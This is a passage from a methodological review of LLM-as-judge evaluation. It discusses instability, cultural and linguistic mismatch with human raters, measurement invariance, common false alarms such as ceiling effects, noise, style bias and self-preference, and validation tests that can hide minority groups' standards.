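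The first attempt at replication also failed. Jha ran the second judge on half as many pairs as the first and found a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 7.3. The effect became significant only after Jha doubled the sample to match the first run. Extending a study after an unwelcome result increases the risk of a false positive, although Jha reports the failure openly and the third judge, from another company, shows a difference in the same direction.

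Jha at first thought that random errors by the judges were hiding part of their lean towards the crowd. If so, more consistent judges should have leaned further, but they leaned less, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Separately, noise in the experts' ratings could make judges appear to lean towards the crowd. If experts agree with each other less often than crowdworkers do, any judge will tend to agree with the experts less, even if it shares their standard. Repeating the comparison on the 2,885 clear cases would be a better test.

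The judges' instability was larger than their lean towards the crowd. Swapping the order of the two replies reversed the three judges' preferences on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. When only the output format changed, from a structured JSON object to a single digit, one judge gave the same verdict on 47.2% of 500 pairs. Of the verdicts that switched between the two replies, 146 moved from the first reply to the second and three moved the other way. Comparisons between rater groups therefore need to test both orders of the replies and use one fixed output format.

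Experts and crowdworkers disagreed over single pairs but ranked the six models identically. Switching from one group to the other changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points (standard deviation 1.9). If the pairs were spread evenly, each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons, and rater noise alone would shift its win rate by only about one point. Some of the difference between experts and crowdworkers is therefore probably real.

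The ranking stayed the same partly by luck, since two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart and each pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance of at least one swap among the nine neighbouring pairs would then be about 87% (1 − 0.8⁹), close to the 86% that Jha reports. With 20 models, at least one swap would be almost certain. This calculation assumes that the shifts would be as large for other models as for these six.

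Experts can also differ systematically from one another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, one examiner gave marks in a different range from the other two. Twenty-two judges gave marks in line with the two, three gave marks in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the lone examiner's range. Two of the three in-between judges still had high overall correlations with the lone examiner, because all the raters agreed on the 12 uncontested answers.

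## How judges perform across cultures and languages

The gaps between American rater groups were mostly small, but across cultures the same judge can match one community's ratings closely and another's hardly at all.

### Five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write 199 short stories about everyday life with diabetes, and an image model illustrated them. Each story features a member of one of five communities, and two to six people from that community scored it from 0 to 100 for cultural alignment, or how well it fitted their lived experience. The scale runs from no recognisable cultural markers to strong, coherent and authentic ones. Five judges that can read both text and images (Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.5 and two Qwen-3.5 models) scored the same stories on this scale, three times each.

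| Community | Raters | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the raters' average | Highest correlation a judge could reach | Judges' actual correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.39 to 0.51 |
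| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.26 to 0.40 |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between stories. A judge's correlation with the average score can be no higher than roughly the square root of that average's reliability.

The weak point of the amaXhosa result is that it rests on only two raters. Both were women aged 25 to 29, and they may share a view of the stories that other amaXhosa people don't. Human disagreement doesn't explain the result, because the two were individually as reliable as the Luo raters, and dividing the judges' correlations by the ceiling raises them only to between 0.30 and 0.46. Chance in the choice of stories doesn't explain it either. With 40 stories per community, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.02 to 0.55 for a correlation of 0.29 and 0.77 to 0.93 for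 one of 0.87, so the two don't overlap.

### What the correlations leave out

None of the studies discussed here appears to test for measurement invariance, but some of their results suggest which level of invariance might fail. If we plot a judge's scores against each community's average ratings, a higher line for one community suggests a difference in intercepts, and a flatter line suggests a difference in loadings. If the criteria relate to each other differently in one community, the difference is structural.

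Correlations alone can't tell these apart. A correlation ignores the intercept, and it depends not only on the slope but also on how much the stories vary:

correlation = slope × (standard deviation of people's scores / standard deviation of judge's scores)

Suppose a judge's score is always 10 + 0.8 × the people's score, plus random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 in one community and 5 in another, the judge's scores correlate with them at 0.85 in the first and 0.37 in the second. The judge has the same intercept and loading in both communities, so the correlations differ only because people's scores for the stories vary more in the first.

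People in the Xichangana community gave nearly every story a low score (mean 24.5, standard deviation 4.5), so the judges' correlations there could be modest even if the slope is reasonable. Ochieng and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could check this by fitting a line for each community.

### Average scores that barely move

The averages suggest a large difference in intercepts. Adding the reported gaps between judges and people to the people's own averages gives:

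| | Hausa | AmaXhosa | Kikuyu | Luo | Xichangana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57 | 63 | 76 | 66 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 63 | 61 | 62 | 61 |

GPT-5.5 ranked the Luo stories almost as Luo raters did (r = 0.88), but its average score was nearly the same for communities whose own ratings differed by 52 points. All five judges scored the Xichangana stories 36 to 45 points higher than people did and the Kikuyu stories 2 to 16 points lower.

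Either the judges overlooked real differences in quality, or some communities' raters were stricter than others. Nobody rated another community's stories, so the scores can't show which explanation is right. The focus groups give some support to the first, because Xichangana participants described faults that could well justify low scores. They objected that the stories' Portuguese sounded Brazilian and that a character wore a hat to a medical appointment, which they consider disrespectful.

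Judges' strictness relative to local people also varies in *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 model responses. The responses are stories, creative ideas and practical advice for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. For the three Asian countries, half the responses are in English and half are in the main local language. Two LLM judges and two native speakers from a pool of 44 marked errors in each response.

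In American English, people flagged 2.4 errors per response and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 1.6. In Bengali, people flagged 2.9 and Gemini flagged 9.5. When people reviewed the errors Gemini flagged in Bengali, they accepted 91% of them, though they may have been too ready to agree with an error that came with an explanation. Much of the difference in Bengali is probably real errors that people had missed, so the counts alone don't show that Gemini is lenient in English and harsh in Bengali.

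Comparing cultures by a judge's average scores requires equal intercepts. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, while posing as users from ten countries. Two LLM judges scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The replies averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local people's answers to the World Values Survey, rescaled to the same range. That difference is meaningful only if a judge's 3 and a survey's 3 represent the same outlook, which the correlation of 0.575 between the two judges can't establish.

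The study's comparison of languages is more reliable. When the user wrote in the local language instead of English, Claude's advice became 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's became 0.14 points more individualist. If the judges had simply scored non-English text too high or too low, both models' scores would have moved in the same direction.

### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

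*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 judges on two Indian benchmarks. Its main result comes from five of those judges and 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people rated every answer on three rubrics. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Last figure as a share of human agreement |
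|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less.

The researchers describe the gap geometrically. They subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and treat the remaining list of 1,182 numbers as an arrow in a space with 1,182 dimensions. The angle between two arrows is

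angle = arccos(|correlation|)

An angle of 0° means the scores are perfectly correlated, 60° means a correlation of 0.5, and 90° means no correlation. To compare judges fairly with people, Mukherjee and colleagues set one person aside, average the other two people's scores, and measure how far the judge and the person set aside each are from that average. A judge compared with the average of all three people would have an easier target than a person compared with one colleague.

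On task quality, the judges were 60.7° from the average and the third person was 56.4° from it, a gap of 4.3°. The gap was larger on linguistic acceptability (11.0°) and hallucinations (9.3°).

For a single rubric, the angle is a correlation on another scale. Converting the angles back into correlations and dividing the judges' correlation by the third person's gives the same 58%, 66% and 88%. Like any correlation, the angle doesn't measure how strict a rater is or how widely they spread their scores.

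Combining the correlations with the spread of scores, which the researchers report separately, gives a rough slope. The judges' scores were 69% to 78% as spread out as a single person's. On linguistic acceptability, when one person's score is a point higher, another person's is about 0.36 points higher on average and a judge's only about 0.15. On task quality, the figures are 0.47 for another person and 0.29 for a judge. The judges' weaker slopes suggest that they have lower loadings than people, but these figures pool all eight languages, so they don't show that loadings differ between languages.

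The geometry is more useful for working out what a panel of judges can achieve. Averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each judge and keeps whatever they share. On task quality, the average of two judges was closer to the human average than the third person was. On linguistic acceptability, the average of five judges was still 67.6° from the human average, compared with 64.4° for the third person, and the researchers estimate that the average of an unlimited number of similar judges would still be 66.5° away.

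Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference between rubrics to whether an answer can be checked. Task quality measures whether a response meets the task's requirements, so people and judges can look for the same facts. Linguistic acceptability depends on what sounds natural to a native speaker, and judges trained on similar text may share preferences that native speakers don't have. This explanation is plausible, but the study has only one verifiable rubric. Classifying hallucinations as subjective is also questionable, because whether an answer contains unsupported content is largely a factual matter. Judges may do badly on the hallucination rubric because they lack the local knowledge to check the answers.

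The researchers also calculate, from the human ratings alone, how many dimensions the ratings vary along, and they propose using this measure to predict where judges will fail. It is about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the other two rubrics. But for three raters whose ratings have equal spread and are equally correlated, the measure is 3 / (1 + 2r²), where r is the correlation between two raters. That gives 2.1 when r is 0.45 and 2.4 when r is 0.36, so the measure mostly reflects how much the raters agree. The researchers acknowledge that it adds little once they account for that agreement.

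On the second benchmark, about community health, 14 judges had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings. The benchmark merges the ratings of 15 people without identifying the raters, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed with each other. Noisy human ratings could explain much of the low correlation.

### Which errors and criteria judges handle

A judge can also notice different faults than local people do. *JuICE* combined the errors that people and models had marked, kept the 7,470 that human reviewers accepted, and asked other judges to find them. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.51, where F1 combines the share of listed errors that a judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are on the list. People also disagreed with one another, accepting between 64% and 87% of the errors that another person had marked, depending on the country and language.

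| Type of error | Share found by the six best judges |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | 36% to 72% |
| False facts about a culture | 38% to 69% |
| Wrong connotations | 25% to 55% |
| Missing cultural context | 19% to 31% |

For example, one story set in Indonesia describes the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, although many Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and spirits. A judge that checks only facts would find no error there, so its score for cultural quality would mostly reflect factual accuracy. A local reader might also care about connotation.

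That is a difference in structure between judges and people, but invariance concerns differences between groups. The evidence on those is more reassuring, because the judges had a similar weakness in all seven combinations of country and language. On average, the 14 judges found a smaller share of the errors that require interpretation than of other errors, with a gap of 3 to 10 percentage points depending on the combination.

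The overall scores vary far more. The best F1 was 0.62 in Bengali and 0.34 in American English, more likely because the errors differ than because judges understand Bangladesh better than the United States. Of the errors people marked, 70% required interpretation in American English, compared with 36% in Bengali. The models also contributed more to the Bengali list, which averages 11.6 errors per response. Each person marked about 2.9 of these, so roughly half the list or more must have come from the models alone. Other models may find such errors easier to spot.

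*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a criterion can change its meaning. The researchers used Google Translate to translate English responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six judges then answered yes or no on six criteria, including whether the response refused the request and whether it was culturally sensitive. A consistent judge would give the same answers about a response in every language.

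On 56 responses to requests about violence and similar harms, each judge rated refusal consistently across languages (Krippendorff's α between 0.86 and 0.99), but agreement on cultural sensitivity ranged from 0.02 to 0.80. A refusal usually contains explicit wording that survives translation, whereas cultural sensitivity is much more open to interpretation. In its English and Hindi explanations, one judge sometimes used "cultural sensitivity" to mean that the response mentioned cultural details, and sometimes that it avoided stereotypes.

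The result for refusal does not hold for the study's other set, 300 responses to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. There the judges gave the same verdict on refusal in over 99% of comparisons, but α ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 for the five judges where it could be calculated. Almost none of these responses was a refusal, and when nearly every label is "no", changing one or two labels can reduce α to zero.

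A low α doesn't prove that the criterion's meaning changes with the language, which would be a structural failure. A judge that interprets cultural sensitivity the same way in every language but is stricter in Hindi would also have a low α. The six judges hardly agreed with each other about cultural sensitivity even in English (α = 0.03), so language isn't the only cause of inconsistent verdicts, and the criterion itself may be too vague. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which language's verdicts are right or whether people would have been more consistent.

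### Separating language, translation and culture

In most of these designs, several things change at once. The Xichangana stories were the only ones in Portuguese, so their inflated scores could be due to the language, the culture or the raters. The comparison between the two Kenyan communities is easier to interpret because both sets of stories were in English. Every judge's correlation was clearly higher for the Luo stories than for the Kikuyu ones, and neither translation nor human disagreement explains the gap. A narrower range of quality among the Kikuyu stories might explain it, since Kikuyu raters gave them an average of 76 out of 100.

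The Indian benchmark has between 60 answers (Odia) and 300 (Hindi) per language, and people agree with each other more in some languages than in others. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation between two people's ratings was 0.50 in Hindi and 0.19 in Kannada. Judges agreed with each other more than with people in all eight languages, but the difference ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. There are too few answers per language to rank the languages reliably by how well judges perform in them.

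*JuICE* lets us compare judges across languages within a country. Judges found a larger share of the errors that require interpretation when the response was in English, by 7 percentage points in Indonesia and 5 in Bangladesh. This suggests that language matters even when the culture is the same. However, the models wrote new responses in each language instead of translating them, so the English errors may have been easier to find.

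Vishnubhotla and colleagues use translations to hold the content constant, which makes their design the best of these for isolating the effect of language. But machine translation can change a response's tone, and a phrase that is considerate in English may not be considerate in Telugu, so a judge could be right to change its verdict.

A study could separate the effects of language and culture by having bilingual people from two communities rate the same outputs in a shared language and in carefully checked translations. If the judge's scores change between languages while the bilingual raters' scores stay the same, the problem is how the judge handles the language. If the two communities disagree about the same text in the same language and the judge's scores consistently match one community's, culture is the more likely cause.

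## False alarms and missed differences

A comparison can suggest bias in a judge that treats two groups equally, usually because the groups' outputs differ in a way the evaluator hasn't allowed for. It can also miss real bias because the data are too few or too coarse, or because the statistic measures something other than bias. Most of these errors are fairly easy to check for.

### Scores at the ends of the scale

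A judge that scores from 1 to 5 can't record improvement above 5. Suppose extra tuning improves a reply from A's model and a reply from B's model by one point each, and the judge is accurate up to 5. A's reply rises from 3.0 to 4.0, but B's rises only from 4.5 to 5.0. The measured gains are 1.0 and 0.5, so an evaluator could conclude that the judge underrates improvements in B's model.

The limit affects average scores well below 5. If the quality of a model's replies is normally distributed around 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the limit lowers the average score to 4.37. Raising quality by 0.5 then raises the average score by only 0.31, whereas the same improvement from 3.0 raises it by 0.49.

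The fully crossed design can also produce a false alarm if the judge is more lenient than people. Suppose people give a reply from A's model 3.5 and one from B's model 4.3, and the judge adds a point to each score, up to the maximum of 5. It scores them 4.5 and 5.0. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5, so the judge seems to underrate B's model even though it is equally lenient with both.

This is likely to happen often, because *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' scores bunch near the top of the scale, with frequent ties. Evaluators should first check what share of each group's outputs gets the highest or lowest score. If the shares differ, they can repeat the analysis on outputs whose initial scores were well away from both ends of the scale.

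*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a study of how prior scores influence a judge, tested whether a ceiling effect explained a drop in scores. The drop was 0.21 points larger for each point closer to the ceiling (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41). But scores away from the ceiling also fell, by 0.23 points on average, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation. Part of the 0.21 may be regression to the mean, since a first score that is high by luck tends to be followed by a lower one.

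Another option is a Tobit model, which treats a 5 as "5 or more" and estimates effects on the underlying scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one to check whether a ceiling had hidden changes in people's attitudes, and found no evidence that it had. For whole-number scores, the ordinal models in earlier sections are usually a better choice. If nearly every output gets a 5, no statistical model can recover much, and evaluators need harder prompts or a more demanding rubric.

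A judge that rarely gives the lowest score can hide real differences. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots reinforce users' one-sided attachment to them, subtracts scores in control conversations from scores in test conversations. One of its two judges rarely gave a 0, so control conversations averaged 1.21 with that judge and 0.29 with the other. In one set of 24 tests, 22 were significant with the judge that used 0 freely, but only 12 with the judge that avoided it, which also reversed the effects for the two Claude models. The models' ranking hardly changed, so only rerunning the tests with another judge exposed the problem.

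### Noisy and broken text

Typos and slang can make a judge find bias in neutral text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 3,822 model-written responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. Each judge decided whether a response pointed to one person, the other or neither, then judged it again with typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation added. Verdicts changed from neutral to biased up to 120 times as often as the reverse.

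The size of the problem depends on the judge. Llama-3.1-8B changed 12.3% of its verdicts, GPT-5.4 2.1% and Gemma-4-12B 1.8% when several kinds of noise were combined at a level close to ordinary user text. Replacing internet slang such as "lol" with particles from other varieties of English, such as "lah" and "yaar", raised Llama's rate from 10.6% to 12.0%. A model tuned to people who write informally could therefore seem more biased than it is, especially when the judge is small.

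Even noise with no direction would produce some asymmetry, because two of the three possible verdicts count as biased. If Llama had replaced its verdicts at random, neutral ones would have become biased about 2.5 times as often as the reverse. A ratio of 120 is far higher than that, but a ratio of 2 or 3 would be weak evidence. A verdict also counted as biased whenever the judge picked a person, and Ryu and colleagues didn't check whether the choice matched a stereotype.

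To check for this problem, evaluators can have the judge score copies of B's outputs with corrected spelling and copies of A's outputs with similar noise added. If the gap between the models changes with the noise, the judge's scores depend on surface features of the text.

They should also check for broken outputs. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English answers in which a length limit accidentally cut one model's false answers to a few words. This produced a statistically robust 32-point difference between the languages. Comparing the lengths of each group's outputs and reading the shortest ones would catch most such faults.

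### Separating style from substance

Group-tuned models may differ in length, formatting or dialect as well as in the quality being tested. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured how much format affects judges' preferences by giving five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings and bullet points) and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

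Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, whereas four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that the judges' preference isn't only due to markdown being easier to read. But two people can't represent any population, and some groups may like markdown more.

Length bias differs between judges. When one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no content, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer answer (+0.44) and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one (−0.12). With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 could easily be chance. Soumik also tested answers that had been cut short, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore mark down padding and still detect missing content. Evaluators who correct for length shouldn't assume that every judge rewards it.

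The same idea works for group-tuned models. Evaluators rewrite every output in one plain style, have someone confirm that the content is unchanged, and collect scores for both versions from the judge and from both populations. These invented figures are the average score of A's model minus that of B's:

| Scored by | Original style | Same plain style | Part due to style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
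| Raters in A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Raters in B | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The judge and both populations rate A's model 0.1 points higher on substance. The judge rewards A's style far more than either population does, so most of the 0.5-point gap is a measurement difference, whichever population's ratings are used as the standard. Without the human ratings, an evaluator would know that style accounts for 0.4 points of the gap but not whether the judge is wrong to reward it.

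The method is weakest when style is part of what is being measured, as with emotional awareness. For example, converting a dialect into standard English can remove warmth that its speakers would notice. Rewriting A's outputs in B's style and B's in A's helps, because a fault the rewriting introduces should then affect both models.

### Differences in what the groups were given

A judge can also appear biased because it saw different material for each group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tests language models for racial bias in decisions such as hiring. The effect of race seemed to depend on how the instructions were worded, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers compared the wordings on the same applications (the interaction was −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06).

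*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found something similar in peer review. LLM-assisted reviews seemed especially lenient towards LLM-assisted papers. Among papers that had both kinds of review, LLM-assisted reviews scored 0.34 points higher than human ones for LLM-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for other papers. The remaining difference of 0.10 between these two gaps is only weak evidence of favouritism (p = 0.058). The equivalent check for group-tuned models is to have every model answer the same prompts.

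Real differences in quality can also look like favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families judge one another's answers. A common measure of how much each family favours its own answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of that family's answers, so it was mostly measuring quality. When the paper compared judges on the same answers, each family's judge chose its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than other judges did. The bias was real, but the original measure couldn't show its size. Evaluators should therefore check whether the judge shares a family with only one of the models they are comparing.

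Human ratings can also create a false alarm. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the revised version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper, separates real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of forcing raters to choose one answer. Suppose raters in populations A and B all think either a 3 or a 4 is reasonable for a reply, but raters in A usually choose 4 and raters in B usually choose 3. A judge that gives the reply a 4 seems to favour A's standard, but letting raters mark every score they consider reasonable would show that both populations accept a 4.

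### Small samples, coarse scores and averages

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a judge is fair. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference about 2.8 times its standard error. In the earlier example with 10 raters per group, the standard error was 0.23 points, so the true difference would have to be at least about 0.64 points for the study to have that chance of detecting it. With 100 raters per group, it would have to be at least 0.22 points.

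Evaluators need an equivalence test to support a claim of no meaningful bias. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* set its margin for ratings at 0.09 points. It reports one estimate of 0.01 with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, and another of 0.01 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, but only the narrower interval rules out a difference larger than the margin.

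Whole-number scores can also hide a preference. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) studied judges that score speech. One judge gave the same average score to recordings and to louder copies of them, but preferred the louder copy 59% of the time when it compared the two directly. Another gave 84% to 86% of recordings the same score after the researchers added silence, yet chose the version with added silence only 7% of the time. Evaluators who find no difference in scores can have the judge compare pairs of matched outputs in both orders.

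Opposite errors can cancel out in an average. If a judge is 0.4 points too strict with young conservatives and 0.4 points too lenient with old ones, and the two groups are equally large, its average error for conservatives is zero and it appears to treat them fairly. Evaluators should report bias estimates with uncertainty intervals for subgroups as well as overall, even when the overall bias is zero.

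A small inequality in the judge's errors can cancel a real improvement in the same way. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a new version of a model raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge's ordinary errors shrink this gain from 2.0 percentage points to 1.7. If the judge is also 3 points worse at recognising the new version's good outputs, it misses another 0.03 × 65, or 1.95 points, and the improvement appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Estimating the judge's sensitivity separately for each model from human-labelled outputs checks for this problem.

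### Judges that agree but share an error

Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, as the Indian-language ratings suggested. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* gives an example from the Thai bar exam. When the researchers left out one answer at a time, agreement (Krippendorff's α) stayed between 0.23 and 0.49 among three examiners and between 0.67 and 0.82 among three LLM judges. But the gap came from three answers on a point that the regulations don't settle. The two examiners who read the point alike had an α of 0.76, within the LLMs' range. The LLMs seemed more reliable than the examiners because none of them took the third examiner's view.

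Adding judges does little to solve this. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the average of their scores is only as precise as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.6 are about as precise as 1.6 independent judges. Evaluators have to compare the judges with raters from B instead.

### Stable judges that miss real changes

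A judge that gives everything a 4 would show no bias in any test. Chen and colleagues therefore tested seven judges for how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a change of register, and how often it changes after an edit that should matter. The second measure is construct sensitivity. Chen and colleagues call the first "invariance", but it compares two versions of one text, so it differs from measurement invariance, which concerns groups.

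The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Human annotators confirmed which edits should change the answer. Verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. Judges were 12 percentage points better at noticing edits that made a claim cover more situations than edits that stated it with more certainty.

The 31.9% figure depends on a strict cut-off. The researchers asked for graded scores and set the cut-off so that harmless edits rarely changed a verdict. A looser cut-off would catch more meaningful edits but also react to more harmless ones. Still, a judge that changed verdicts at random would have reacted to about 5.5% of both kinds, so these judges do detect some meaningful edits. Scientific overclaiming is also a narrow construct, and judges could be more or less sensitive to emotional awareness.

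This test would be most useful for comparing groups if evaluators edited both models' outputs. They could remove the sentence that acknowledges the user's feelings from replies by A's model and B's model, then confirm with raters that quality falls equally. If the judge's score drops by 0.8 points for A and 0.3 for B, its loadings are probably unequal. As with the altered essays in Meng and colleagues' study, evaluators don't have to match different outputs on quality.

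A simpler check is to have the judge score outputs of known quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) did this with benchmark answers known to be right or wrong. On a five-point scale, judges scored right answers 1.59 points higher than wrong ones, and 3.30 points higher when they could see the correct answer. The statistical model for the scores can converge even if the judge barely separates good answers from bad, so evaluators have to check both convergence and separation.

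### Reliability figures that describe the outputs

Classical test theory offers reliability statistics that need no human labels, which makes them tempting for comparing a judge's performance across groups. One is KR-20, for rubrics with K yes/no criteria:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

Here p is the share of outputs that pass a criterion. The coefficient is high when outputs that pass one criterion tend to pass the others. Like the reliability coefficients mentioned earlier, it depends on the outputs as well as the judge.

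*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows that KR-20 can depend much more on how much the answers vary than on the judge's errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers constructed so that every correct verdict was known, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the known correct verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

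Two other statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, can be mistaken for pass/fail accuracy. Even for error-free verdicts, the dependability index, which compares scores' distances from the pass mark, was between 0.54 and 0.68. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85 for the same verdicts because it counts the choice of criteria as a source of error. The judge's actual pass/fail accuracy was between 90% and 96%.

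KR-20 can differ between two models just because one model's replies vary less, and it can be similar even when accuracy differs. In the simulations, KR-20 was 0.451 with a 10% error rate on moderately varied answers and 0.457 with a 20% error rate on more varied answers.

As a check, the paper calculates the same coefficient from correct labels and compares the two. For a construct such as emotional awareness, those labels would have to come from a named population. Error rates in each direction are more informative than any of the coefficients. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present, a leniency that KR-20 doesn't show.

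### Passing validation by following the majority

The alternative annotator test, by Calderon and colleagues, checks whether an LLM can replace a human rater. It leaves out each rater in turn and tests whether the LLM agrees with the remaining raters at least as well as that rater does, within a margin. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters. The test requires the same people to rate every output, which is rare in large datasets.

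Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test resamples the outputs many times, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one with the LLM's. It then compares Krippendorff's α with and without the replacement. The LLM passes if, in at least about 95% of the resamples,

α with the LLM + 0.1 × (1 − α of people alone) > α of people alone

If people's α is 0.40, replacing one rating may lower it by up to 0.06. About 100 outputs are often enough. In the researchers' simulations, LLMs that were less noisy than people passed 88% of the time with 100 outputs and 98% with 200.

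Another simulation used two groups of raters who disagreed about the correct label, with splits ranging from nine and one to five and five. An LLM that followed the larger group passed at high rates, even when it was somewhat noisier than the people. When the larger group dominated, an LLM that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it was less noisy than the people.

When two groups of raters disagree about an output and there is no noise, an LLM's agreement with a random rater depends on the size of the group it follows. With nine raters in one group and one in the other, an LLM that follows the larger group agrees with a random rater 90% of the time, and one that follows the smaller group 10%. Two randomly chosen raters agree 80% of the time. With five raters in each group, two raters agree 44% of the time and either LLM agrees with a random rater 50% of the time, so neither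 LLM has an advantage over the other.

The result is correct if evaluators need one label per output and have chosen the pool of raters as their standard, which is a form of shared-standard fairness. A judge that usually contradicts the pool should then fail. The result is wrong if the judge is supposed to represent the smaller group, because the test then rejects the judge that represents the group faithfully and accepts one that ignores it.

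For this second purpose, Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately on each group's ratings. They tried this on the safety ratings in DICES. Four LLMs passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters and in two other groups.

These failures are weak evidence of bias because all of them were narrow. Even a judge with a 90% chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups would fail in at least one about 75% of the time. The passes are also hard to interpret, because the researchers advise using the test only where people's α is at least 0.2, and α was below that in eight of the 13 groups. Latinx raters had the highest α, 0.25, so the LLMs had more agreement to preserve in that group and a smaller margin.

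Their other variant needs no group labels. It also fails an LLM that raises agreement by more than the margin, because overly consistent labels hide real variation between people. This should catch some judges that follow the majority, but it can't show which group a judge neglects. It also needs much more data, since LLMs exactly as noisy as people passed only 36% of the time with 200 outputs and 52% with 300. Testing within groups is better where group labels exist. Neither variant can detect errors that the judge shares with the raters.

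### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One model gains less from the same improvement | Scores cut off at 5 | Count top scores; repeat away from the limit |
| One model's text seems more biased or toxic | Typos, slang or cut-off outputs | Score clean and noisy copies; read the shortest outputs |
| One model scores higher throughout | The judge rewards its format or length | Have the judge and both populations score matched rewrites |
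| The gap depends on which prompts are included | The groups had different prompts | Compare on shared prompts |
| No significant difference | Too few raters, or opposite effects | Run an equivalence test; estimate subgroups separately |
| Several judges agree closely | A shared error | Compare with each population's ratings |
| All groups get similar scores | The judge barely responds to quality | Edit the quality and compare the change in score |
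| Reliability differs between groups | One group's outputs vary less | Calculate the same figure from human labels |
| The judge passes with pooled raters | It follows the largest group | Repeat the test within each group |

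## What to do when the judge fails the test

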